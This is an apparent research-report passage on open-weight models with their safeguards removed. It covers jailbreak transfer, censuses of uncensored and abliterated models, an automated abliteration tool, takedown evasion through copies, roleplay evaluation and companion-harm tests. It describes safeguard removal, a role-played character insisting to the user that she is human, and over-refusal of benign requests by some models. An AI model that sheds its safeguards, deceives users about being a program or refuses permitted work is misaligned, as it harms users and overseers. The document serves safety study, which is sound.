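Prompts that people had written mainly for ChatGPT worked about as well on ChatGLM and Vicuna as on the closed models. A developer of open-weight models could therefore learn from a forum that only discusses closed ones. However, ChatGLM and Vicuna were small models from the spring of 2023, so these results don't show how current models would respond.

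Shen and colleagues published their prompts, partly so that others could use them to build defences. They also reported their results to OpenAI, FlowGPT and the developers of all three open-weight models. When they submitted the study, only LMSYS, the group that developed Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

Dolly's developer had not given it safety training like ChatGPT's, and the average jailbreak made no difference to its answers about illegal activity. An uncensored model likewise has few refusals left for a jailbreak to overcome. Its users also don't need jailbreak prompts, which often fail and averaged 555 tokens in Shen and colleagues' collection. Once one person has altered the weights and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it.

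Unlike a jailbreak for ChatGPT, a jailbreak for a local model keeps working for as long as the user keeps the same file. Prompts also remain useful to people who can't alter the weights, including those who use a hosting company to access a large open-weight model that won't run on their own computer. Where people can get altered models, they share those too. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual images of people without their consent, found 4chan users discussing downloadable model variants alongside jailbroken general-purpose models. Testing a new model against known jailbreaks does not cover the risk from altered models, and a recent article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point recommends that tests before an open release also measure how well the model resists abliteration.

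## Counts of models with safeguards removed

Three research projects have tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face, with totals of 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360. Each project counted something different, so the totals aren't directly comparable, and all three include thousands of compressed copies. The number of separately made uncensored models is much smaller, probably around 3,500 by early 2026.

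### How researchers found the models

The simplest way to find uncensored models is to search for the words their makers use. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay", and kept only the models that generate text. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. A repository is a folder on Hugging Face with its own page, and it usually holds one model, sometimes in several versions.

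Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also tried to count uncensored models whose pages don't describe them that way. They gathered 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "NSFW" (not safe for work), and linked each model to the models and datasets it came from. They then labelled 2,436 models as censored or uncensored from their tags and descriptions, and trained a neural network to label the rest from their links. For example, an uncensored model fine-tuned on toxic text is probably still uncensored. The network classed 11,598 models as uncensored as of July 2025. It classified about 99 per cent of the labelled models correctly, but those were the easy cases because their pages showed whether they were censored.

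The most recent count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the security research company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for 55 terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, and added everything that 15 prolific makers published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent as false positives, which left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (blends of several models) and 178 harmful datasets.

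| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | September 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| How models were selected | search terms and filters | search terms and links between models | search terms and an AI classifier |
| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | about half | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Uncensored models tested | 20 | 84 | none |

### What the totals include

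Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951, close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. The similarity is partly a coincidence. 10a Labs counted only models published since January 2024, and at its average rate it would have found about 1,600 originals by July 2025. Lin and colleagues went back to 2022 and used a much looser definition.

Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without safety training. The models on the list were downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 each. Roughly 40 per cent of those downloads were of seven original releases by Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. The download figures are therefore a poor measure of demand for altered models.

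Sokhansanj's search counted any model that matched the word "roleplay", but a model trained for roleplay may still refuse harmful requests. Terms such as "unlock" and "freed" are also broad. 10a Labs' false alarms show how many irrelevant results a search like this can return.

10a Labs tried to remove such results with a single pass by one AI classifier, GPT-5. No person checked a sample, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often GPT-5 was wrong. The count could be too high, because GPT-5 may have misclassified some ordinary models as uncensored, or too low, because the search would have missed any uncensored model whose maker avoided the usual words.

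None of these totals is a count of users. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, but Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people they represent, and someone who rents a new machine in the cloud has to download the model again. Sokhansanj's whole collection, including the roleplay models, had only slightly more downloads than one popular model with its safety training intact, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million at the time.

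NPR reported in spring 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). That is well below 10a Labs' total because abliteration is only one way to remove refusals. It is well above the number of originals, most likely because the listing includes compressed copies. Lin and colleagues found 548 abliterated models in 2025, but they put compressed copies in a separate category, so their figure can't be compared directly with NPR's.

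*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with at least one of three tags that indicate missing safeguards. 10a Labs counted about twice as many in March, but it searched more widely and used many more terms, so the difference doesn't show that the number fell.

### Whether the altered models answer harmful requests

A label on a web page doesn't prove that a model has stopped refusing. Sokhansanj therefore gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent on average, and the unmodified models with 19.2 per cent. (10a Labs cites an earlier version of the study, which gave 74.1 per cent for the modified models.)

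GPT-5 judged the answers and counted partial compliance as compliance. Sokhansanj checked 300 of its judgements by hand and disagreed with only one about whether the model had complied. Sokhansanj also tried Meta's Llama 3.3 as a judge, but its judgements matched the human ones only 68 per cent of the time.

The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the 20 models weren't a random sample. Sokhansanj took one from each base family, favouring large and recent models. There were also only five unmodified models, so one unusual case strongly affects their average. A DeepSeek model complied with 39 per cent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent.

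The requests ranged from help with fraud to a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which is a problem under Chinese rules but harmless to most readers elsewhere. The results by category suggest that the average doesn't hide a failure to answer the worst requests. Compliance with harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75 per cent. Compliance rose least for requests for biased content, possibly because people who alter models care less about those refusals.

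Lin and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They took 12 models made by each of four methods and tested them alongside the models they came from, using 55 harmful requests:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Most of the models that people merged or compressed were already uncensored. The last row matters most for the counts because it shows that a compressed copy of an uncensored model answers harmful requests about as often as the original.

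The test was crude because Lin and colleagues counted any answer as compliance unless it contained one of 227 phrases typical of refusals, so a garbled reply would have passed. They also had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged 4.24 and the censored ones 1.94, so most of the replies probably weren't garbled, though the ratings can't establish that an answer would work. The uncensored models still failed to comply about 31 per cent of the time. The Combating Terrorism Center describes a pilot test about terrorism that found almost no safeguards left on abliterated models.

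### Makers and repackagers

10a Labs divides the people behind these uploads into two tiers: makers, who remove a model's refusals, and repackagers, who publish compressed copies of the models makers have made public. It identified at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24 per cent of the makers also repackaged models. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinate, and they don't need to, because anyone can compress a public file.

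Many people make uncensored models. About 61 per cent of makers published only one, while 22 accounts published 31 per cent of the originals. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. The largest account takes requests on a public page, which has had about 3,000 discussions, so what it compresses depends partly on what users ask for. Another has converted more than 26,000 models, but 10a Labs counted only 364 of its uploads as uncensored copies. Its owner seems to compress nearly every model, whether or not the model refuses requests.

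Dividing the 8,164 copies by the 3,471 originals gives 2.35 copies per original, which 10a Labs rounds to 2.4. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, and without that maker the average falls to 1.9. The ratio may be slightly too high, because the count would include a 2024 copy of a 2023 model but not the original, which fell outside the period.

It isn't clear how much people rely on compressed copies. 10a Labs argues that an uncompressed model isn't really available to most people who build applications. Sokhansanj's figures seem to contradict this, since compressed versions made up 47.5 per cent of repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads. The 10.1 per cent is probably too low, however, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and warns that these are unreliable. Sokhansanj also found that the account 10a Labs identifies as the largest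 repackager had 21.5 per cent of all downloads, more than any other account. If the 10.1 per cent were right, most of that account's downloads would have to be of uncompressed models, which seems unlikely.

### Why copies outlast a removal

A compressed copy is a complete model that loads nothing from the original's page, so it keeps working after the original disappears. If Hugging Face deletes a maker's upload, the copies stay up on other people's accounts until somebody finds and deletes each one. Even then, anyone who has saved the files can upload the model again.

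Copies also spread to other sites. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other hubs and found 3,826 of them, or 33 per cent. Most were on OpenCSG and ModelScope. Smaller hubs often import models from Hugging Face to make their own collections more attractive, and deleting a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove the imported copies. The researchers searched by account and model name, so they would have missed any renamed copies.

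10a Labs reports that after it collected its data, one of the three largest repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face, along with all its models. It doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. 10a Labs claims the account's 936 uncensored copies are still available elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of them are. Those copies made up 11 per cent of all the copies in the census, so losing them may have made some models harder to find, at least for a while.

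There is better evidence of what users do when a site announces a removal, although it concerns image models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the model-sharing site Civitai announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models of real people. The announcement gave users time to organise on Discord and download the models before they disappeared, and they then uploaded them to Hugging Face.

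10a Labs suggests that changes at a few large repackagers would affect the supply more than action against makers would. On Hugging Face, that is probably true in the short run, because three accounts uploaded more than half of the copies. But compressing a model takes little skill, and Hugging Face offers a service that does it, so other people could take over. Closing a repackager's account could also remove thousands of ordinary models.

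### Growth after automation

Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals usually took some knowledge of how models work internally. A free tool that automates abliteration then became available. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals.

Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. People who used the tool published 4.6 models each on average, compared with 2.1 for those who used further training, so the tool seems to have encouraged people to keep publishing after their first model.

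The tool may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other or unidentified methods, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, because 21 per cent of all originals have no indication of the method used. The earlier average includes the quieter months of early 2024, so the rate just before November 2025 could have been higher than 89.

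However, Sokhansanj found that growth seemed to be slowing in the summer of 2025. If so, the number of originals wasn't already on course to reach 338 a month when the tool appeared, which makes it more likely that the tool caused much of the jump.

People mostly alter whichever models are available. In 10a Labs' data, Chinese models were the basis for 1 per cent of new uploads in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Most of these Chinese models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide use and sees no sign that the people altering models prefer Chinese ones for their own sake.

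Microsoft's Phi models may be an exception. Their share of Sokhansanj's collection fell from 3.5 per cent before March 2025 to 1.4 per cent afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suspects that their training makes the refusals harder to remove. If so, other developers would want to know, because it would mean that hobbyists had tried to remove refusals from these models and failed with some of them. But none of the 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested was a Phi model, and the share may have fallen just because Phi became less popular.

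### Applications, commerce and crime

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use uncensored models or recommend them to users. More than a third were general chatbots, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16 per cent each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the missing safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

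The 25 per cent figure is uncertain, because no human checked these classifications either. It is also based on what the applications are for, so it doesn't show that they work or that anyone uses them. All 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of around seven each (users give a star to a project they like).

Lin and colleagues had two people review each GitHub project in their own search. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models and classed 14 of them, or 6 per cent, as malicious. All 14 were for sexual roleplay or storytelling. Part of the difference from 10a Labs' result must come from what the researchers counted as malicious.

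The growth in applications doesn't seem to come from a larger supply of models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the rise began before the automated tool existed. 10a Labs links the growth to a separate model registry that makes installation very easy. About 43 per cent of the applications mention this registry, and 30 per cent of all applications use a single family of uncensored models available there. Most of the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face probably have few or no users.

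Some of this work has become commercial. One company in 10a Labs' study paid the maker of a popular family of uncensored models to produce a new one. Community repackagers then made 73 copies of that model, as they would for a hobbyist's, and 77 GitHub projects use either the model or the company's service. The company also sells access to a model altered with the automated tool. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running on uncensored models, most of them for sexual roleplay. Nearly half of these sites used at least one model whose licence forbids commercial use.

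Criminals also sell uncensored models. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* describes a subscription service, priced at $35 to $75 a month, that the security company Sophos found on a hacking forum. The seller claimed to have built the model, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is based on Qwen. When Sophos asked for simple malware, the service supplied code, but nobody ran it.

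Uncensored models are still a small part of what criminals discuss. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models, which fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that AI remains a minor topic on cybercrime forums. But listings mostly show what people are selling, and a criminal who runs a free model at home has no need to advertise it. Models without safeguards also have legitimate users. The head of one AI security company told NPR that the models help with security research and with catching offenders.

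### How Hugging Face applies its rules

Hugging Face can remove any of these models. Its content policy forbids content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to the excerpts in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026). The policy also lets Hugging Face delete files, suspend accounts and moderate other kinds of content as the technology changes. It is dated April 2025, before the automated tool appeared, and ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, recorded no changes to it between May and October 2026.

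Hugging Face has used this power sparingly. Lin and colleagues report that in 2025 its moderators acted only after users complained. About 17 per cent of the models the researchers classed as uncensored carried a "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. The researchers treat the label as a sign that a model breaks the policy, but labelled models were still available. They reported their findings to Hugging Face and the five other hubs, and two of the smaller ones, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements.

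The same gap between policy and practice exists for images. The hub bans sexual images made without the subject's consent. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a 2026 study in which the non-profit AI Forensics prompted nine of the hub's most popular image-editing tools to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so. Only 3 per cent of the tools that AI Forensics audited moderated their output at all.

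By November 2026, Hugging Face had removed one language model that its publisher marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker reports that many other models without safeguards remained. He adds that how Hugging Face follows its own policy has become a more pressing question since Nvidia bought the company. Hugging Face's ban on malicious code clearly covers a model advertised for attacks. The ban is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that never refuses, even if that model would write the same malware on request. If Hugging Face judges models by their descriptions, a maker could avoid removal by rewriting the description without changing the model.

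## Roleplay users as testers of model personas

Roleplay is the main use of the websites that run on uncensored models. Roleplay users are also testers of a kind, though few of them would call themselves that. Someone who spends weeks writing a story with one character will notice when the character's voice changes or when it forgets what happened the day before. A developer who tests a model with single questions will miss most of these faults in the persona.

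### How much roleplay there is

Nobody can count what people type into local models. The best available substitute is traffic data from OpenRouter, a paid service that passes requests on to hundreds of closed and open-weight models running on other companies' servers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in *State of AI*. Roleplay made up about 52 per cent of the tokens that open-weight models processed, followed by programming at 15 to 20 per cent. Three of the study's five authors work for OpenRouter and the other two for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

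The researchers never saw any conversations. OpenRouter randomly sampled about 0.25 per cent of prompts and responses, from users who had agreed to this in return for a lower price. It ran up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt through Google's commercial text classifier and dropped labels in which the classifier had low confidence. The researchers then grouped Google's labels into broader categories. OpenRouter only started labelling requests consistently in May 2025, so the 52 per cent describes roughly the second half of that year.

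A character chat usually opens with a description of the character, so the classifier can detect that setup within the 1,000-character limit, but it can't detect what happens later. It would probably count someone who sets up a pirate captain and has him explain a tax form as a roleplay user.

It's also unclear how much of the roleplay is sexual. Aubakirova and colleagues count adult content as roleplay in the paper but list it separately in the web version. Adult content accounted for 15.4 per cent of roleplay tokens across all models, and role-playing games for nearly 60 per cent. If the adult share was the same for open-weight models, excluding it would reduce the 52 per cent to about 44 per cent. A story that becomes sexual after the first page would still count as a game, so the true adult share may be higher.

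Token counts are a poor guide to the number of users. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the user's program normally resends the whole conversation with every new message. If a character description takes 1,000 tokens and each message takes 200, a chat with 50 messages from each side uses about 560,000 tokens, though the messages themselves total only 20,000. A single question and answer, at 200 tokens each, uses 400, so the chat counts for as much as 1,400 such exchanges.

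Aubakirova and colleagues think roleplay users like open-weight models because these have fewer content filters. They didn't ask any users, though, and price may matter just as much, since roleplay was among the cheaper uses on the platform. Many roleplay users hadn't switched to open-weight models by the end of October 2025, when closed models still handled 42 per cent of roleplay tokens, down from about 70 per cent in May.

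*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), a finance paper, gives later figures for OpenRouter, up to April 2026. By then programming made up 37 per cent of categorised tokens across all models and technology 26 per cent. Roleplay came third, so its share was at most 26 per cent. It still made up a larger share of open-weight models' traffic than of closed models' traffic. A fall in roleplay's overall share wouldn't mean that people were roleplaying less, because total traffic had grown enormously and about half of it now came from requests in which a model used an external tool.

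Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's token use, and they think developers are overrepresented among its users. Its traffic includes no local use. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the most often self-run, where no service can observe their use. People cite privacy as one reason for running models at home, so private stories are probably among the first things they move there.

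### How a character chat works

A chat begins with a character card. *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) includes one for a young neuroscientist from a Japanese science-fiction series. It lists traits such as sarcastic and logical, describes her clothes, and mentions a forum where she posts under a nickname she would never admit to using. It ends with a sample reply so that the model can copy her way of speaking. The user's program puts the card at the start of the model's instructions and adds the conversation below it. When the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, the program has to drop or summarise the oldest part.

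Roleplay users can regenerate a reply or edit it themselves, then continue from whichever version they prefer, so they often see several answers to the same message. This gives them a better idea of how a model usually behaves than the single screenshots that many early jailbreakers kept.

Suppose a user writes a character card for Marta, who has kept a lighthouse alone for thirty years. She is curt, distrusts everyone from the mainland and has never left her island. The user plays a surveyor who has come to measure the tower. In the first reply, Marta tells him to wipe his boots and be gone by dark, which fits her character.

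In his fifth message, the surveyor remarks that a machine could do Marta's job. She should be furious, but she calls it a wonderful idea and thanks him for his honesty. The user asks for two more versions of the reply, gets an angry one and continues from there. By the tenth message, Marta has four times let out a breath she didn't know she was holding. At the fifteenth, the model writes that the surveyor apologises and unpacks his bag, although the surveyor is the user's character and the user wanted him to storm out. At the thirtieth, Marta fondly remembers her schooldays on the mainland. The surveyor then asks how her father died, and instead of a story about a storm, the user gets a polite notice that the model can't discuss death.

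A one-question test would have covered only the first reply, which was fine. Most of the later faults are faults only because of something earlier. Marta's schooldays contradict the card, and the detail about her breath is a fault only because it is repeated.

Faults like these can also build on each other, because the model continues from the text it is given. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, tested this with five real roleplay conversations of more than 20 turns. They kept the user's messages and the plot but rewrote the character's side twice, once to be better and once to be worse. Four models then continued each version. Compared with the original, the better history raised the models' average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse one lowered it by about 0.13.

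Roleplay users' reports about a model depend partly on how willing they are to regenerate its replies. Someone who keeps regenerating until a reply is good builds up a chat history that is better than the model's normal writing, and the model then writes better because of it. A patient user may therefore honestly praise a model that a less patient user finds dull.

It can also be hard to tell what caused a fault. Marta may have forgotten her past because the program dropped the card's details from a long history, because the user had a badly compressed copy of the model, or because the model is bad at long conversations. Some faults depend on settings. Gusev found that Google's Gemma 2 and some other models kept repeating phrases, and dealt with it by making their word choice more random and penalising repetition. A developer who wanted to investigate would need the card, the conversation,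 the settings and the exact model file, but many users won't want to share a private story.

### How users compare models

The simplest way to compare models is to ask other users. Forums with regular recommendation threads collect many opinions quickly, including reports of faults that only appear after days of use. But users try different models with different character cards and settings, so two people who disagree may not have used the same setup. People with strong opinions are also more likely to post.

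Most people, at least on OpenRouter, have little basis for comparing models. Borri and colleagues found that 60 per cent of accounts had used two or more models and 30 per cent had used five or more. Half of the accounts were active on three days or fewer. These figures cover every kind of use, and committed roleplay users may well try more models. Even so, someone recommending a model may have used it for only an evening and tried no others.

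Blind votes deal with one of these problems, the influence of a model's reputation, because voters see replies from two models without knowing which is which. However, a vote on a single reply misses anything that goes wrong later, and voting on a long conversation takes far more time. A company with its own roleplay app can instead look at users' ratings and how many users return, though Gusev notes that this only works for a service that already has many users.

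Some enthusiasts have automated the comparison with home-made rankings, in which one language model grades the writing of others. One of the best known is EQ-Bench, which the independent developer Samuel Paech introduced in 2023 as a test of emotional intelligence. Its site also has a ranking for creative writing, which penalises long answers because judge models tend to prefer them, and another that compares how well models perform as judges. These rankings are quick and anyone can repeat them, but they depend on the judge model's preferences, and PingPong shows how much those can affect the results.

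### What one home-made ranking could measure

Gusev, an independent researcher in Amsterdam, built PingPong because people rarely have time to try every new model by hand. In PingPong, one language model plays a character from a card, a second plays the user, and others grade the conversation. The model playing the user follows a description of a situation. In some situations it acts like an ordinary user, and in others it tries to break the character, for example by convincing the character that it is a bot.

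Gusev tested more than 40 models in English and Russian. Each model had 64 conversations, covering eight characters in eight situations, at a cost of less than $3 per model. The judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored every reply from 1 to 5 for staying in character, entertainment and fluency. The models are now long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method's problems are still relevant.

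To check the judges, Gusev had five people with experience using roleplay models grade 250 English samples and 265 Russian ones. They didn't agree with each other very well, scoring 0.25 in English and 0.34 in Russian on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement in English arose because the annotators weren't native speakers, but taste probably accounts for much of the rest.

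The automatic scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the average human score in both languages. The highest correlation between any two people grading the English samples was 0.55. This doesn't mean that the models are better critics than people, because averaging five people's scores cancels out some of their individual preferences and makes the average easier to predict than any one person's scores. For staying in character, the measure closest to persona drift, the correlation was only about 0.45.

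The choice of judge changed the results considerably. Gusev had six models rank the same eight candidates. Both Anthropic judges ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, while the four judges from other companies all ranked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B first. This could be a coincidence, since there were only two Anthropic judges and eight candidates, but it is what you would expect if models rate writing higher when it resembles their own. Gusev's final version averages the results from one Anthropic judge and one OpenAI judge, which should reduce any such bias.

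The top three models in English also scored too close together to rank reliably, between 4.63 and 4.65 with margins of error of 0.05 to 0.07. The leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused to continue in 28 per cent of its English conversations, although Gusev had chosen characters and situations suitable for a general audience. Refusals are listed in a separate column and don't affect the score, but a user whose story stopped for no reason would probably not consider that model the best.

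Gusev's results had a correlation of 0.53 with EQ-Bench's creative-writing ranking across 21 models, and 0.84 with another automated roleplay test of similar design. Writing and roleplay skills evidently overlap, but a model can write a good short story and still roleplay poorly over a long conversation.

### Simulating particular users

Zhu and colleagues took the problem of taste more seriously. They had five volunteers chat with roleplay models and rate the replies as they went, producing 5,133 rated turns, about 1,000 per person. They then trained a separate model on each volunteer's conversations to imitate how that person wrote and when they quit. The five simulated users chatted with 16 roleplay models playing ten characters, and the researchers ran each combination twice, for a total of 1,600 conversations. The tested model helped shape each conversation from the start.

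To test the simulators, a judge compared a real message with a simulated one and chose which was human. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated message half the time. On average, it chose the simulators' messages 56 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for an ordinary language model given a written profile of the user. The highest rate for any one simulator mentioned here was 68 per cent. The simulators wrote one message at a time from the histories of real conversations, so the test can't show whether they would take a long story in the same direction as the real user.

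Each conversation received three kinds of score: one for the general quality of individual replies, one for the conversation as a whole, and one based on that user's earlier likes and dislikes. On conversations the researchers had held back, the personal scores matched the volunteers' own ratings better than the general ones did, on average. The best model also depended on the user. For example, a user who enjoys a slow romance may dislike the pace another user wants from an adventure.

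Five volunteers are enough to show a problem with community rankings, though they can't represent millions of roleplay users. A pooled vote finds the model that suits the most voters, but it is a poor guide to which one will suit a particular person. It may also mix matters of taste, such as whether Marta should warm to the surveyor, with things anyone would call mistakes, such as her schooldays on the mainland. Complaints about such mistakes are more useful to a developer and probably vary less between groups of users.

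### Testing companions for harm

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a character is harmful, whereas PingPong and the simulated users measure whether it is enjoyable. The paper covers AI companions, which are characters that act as a user's friend, confidant or romantic partner. The risks include familiar ones, such as encouraging self-harm, and some that arise only within a relationship, such as manipulating the user, controlling them or disregarding their feelings.

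The researchers used 13 categories of harm and created 100 test cases for each. Each case combines a simulated user with a particular background and state of mind, a companion designed to suit that user, and a situation that might bring out the harm. The simulated user is instructed to press for the harmful behaviour. The model playing the companion receives only its character card and the conversation, so it has no sign that this is a test. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judges whether the companion behaved harmfully at any point, and its judgements agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators.

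Liao and colleagues ran all 1,300 cases on ten models, in separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The table gives the share of conversations that were unsafe.

| Model | Weights | One turn | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | 3% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | open | 4% | 10% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | open | 3% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M3 | open | 3% | 18% |
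| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | closed | 9% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 17% | 50% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | closed | 23% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | open | 23% | 58% |
| Average | | 10% | 28% |

The differences among open models and among closed models are much larger than the difference between the two groups. None of the ten models is an uncensored copy or a roleplay fine-tune, so the results don't cover many of the models that roleplay users choose.

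The rates also don't show how often real companions cause harm. Liao and colleagues chose the model that simulated users because it provoked the most failures, and real users seldom spend seven turns in a row pushing a companion to mistreat them. The rates are more useful for comparing models and conversation lengths.

Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16 per cent did so at the companion's first reply, and 44 per cent did so after the third. This supports the claim that long chats expose faults that single questions don't.

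New failures became rarer as conversations continued, however. The figures from Liao and colleagues imply between five and six new failures per 100 conversations at each of the second and third replies, and about two at each of the sixth and seventh, probably because the easiest cases had already failed. Longer conversations are still more likely to be unsafe, because one bad reply makes the whole conversation unsafe, but that does not mean companions get steadily more dangerous. If a model had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing at every reply, about half of its seven-turn conversations would be unsafe, well above the 28 per cent they found. Seven turns is short for roleplay, and this test would miss drift that takes a hundred turns to appear.

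### Where the findings went

Researchers have drawn on what roleplay users produce. Gusev took character descriptions from roleplay datasets and websites. He also sorted conversations from the roleplay app Chai by topic, and found that the topics covered by his test situations accounted for 30 per cent of the conversations. Zhu and colleagues wrote 300 new character cards based on what popular characters in large roleplay communities had in common.

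Users also contribute to safety work less directly. The 13 categories in CompanionSafe come from an earlier study of harmful companions, which, like other collections of companion harms, relied on conversations with the companion app Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Liao and colleagues then trained CompanionGuard, a filter that detects harmful replies from companions, on the failures their own test produced. On a 100-point measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, CompanionGuard scored 68, while an open-weight filter from OpenAI with instructions covering the same harms scored 37.

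A Reddit user who posted a screenshot of a possessive Replika companion may have helped to improve a filter two studies later. The user probably didn't think of the post as a safety report. Replika is also a hosted app, so this example doesn't show local-model users finding a fault.

Developers also have reasons to pay attention to roleplay. Aubakirova and colleagues report that roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter. They write that developers have responded to this demand by training on dialogue and working on character consistency, though they don't name the releases. MiniMax, which developed one of the open-weight models in the table, has its own test for long roleplay conversations with simulated users. Zhu and colleagues drew on that test for their general scores.

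This suggests that roleplay users can influence developers without reporting anything, by moving to another model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some users who had stopped using DeepSeek's models later came back, and they think these users had tried the alternatives and preferred DeepSeek. But a developer can learn from such figures only that people left or returned, not whether the characters were too agreeable, too forgetful or too quick to refuse. Complaints about over-refusal, some of which developers have heeded, are easier to act on because the user can point to the reply.

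### When staying in character is the hazard

In one of Gusev's sample conversations, the simulated user tries to persuade the neuroscientist, played by Llama 3.1 405B, that she is a program. She scoffs and insists that she is a human being with thoughts and feelings. This is an excellent answer for a roleplay user, because the character resists a deliberate attempt to break her and is both sarcastic and logical, as the card requires. But the same answer would deceive a lonely person about something important if they had started to wonder whether anyone was really there.

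The tests reflect this conflict. Gusev told the judges to ignore whether a character was rude or violent, and to flag any reply that refused to continue. Liao and colleagues count a conversation as safe if the companion declines or changes the subject. A model playing a cruel husband in a family drama could therefore do well on the first test and fail the second, while a model that stepped out of the story to check on the user could fail the first and do well on the second.

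GPT-4o mini never refused in Gusev's English or Russian conversations and came fourth in the English ranking. In CompanionSafe, however, it was the third-worst model on average, and half of its seven-turn conversations were unsafe. One model's results aren't enough to show that good roleplay conflicts with safety, especially as the two tests used different characters and tried to elicit different behavior. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna do much better on safety, and it would be useful to know whether roleplay users still enjoy them.

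A model could stay in character until the user is in real distress and then step out, but it isn't easy to tell when that is. If the surveyor tells Marta that he no longer sees any point in going home, the user may be writing a good scene or describing their own life. A company that runs a hosted companion has more information, such as the user's age and earlier conversations, and can show a message outside the story. A local model has only the text, and no one else is monitoring the conversation.

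Feedback from roleplay users won't resolve this, because it mostly rewards models that stay in the story. Someone who has become dependent on a companion may give it the highest ratings. Zhu and colleagues' personal scores also depend on what the user does next, including whether they leave the chat. If Marta persuaded a desperate surveyor to stop chatting and call a friend, that could easily count against her.

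## Community findings that model developers acted on

Developers of open-weight models have changed their models or software after users reported problems. In the best-documented cases, users had found software errors or refusals of harmless requests, and the changes made the models more useful. None of the five cases in the table began with a report that a model too readily helped with something dangerous.

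| What users reported | Where | What the developer did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 refused harmless requests | feedback to Meta, which doesn't say through what channel | trained Llama 3 to recognise such requests | fewer refusals |
| Eight errors in Gemma and the software that runs it | Reddit, X and direct contact with Google | pushed fixes | better quality, mainly for fine-tuners |
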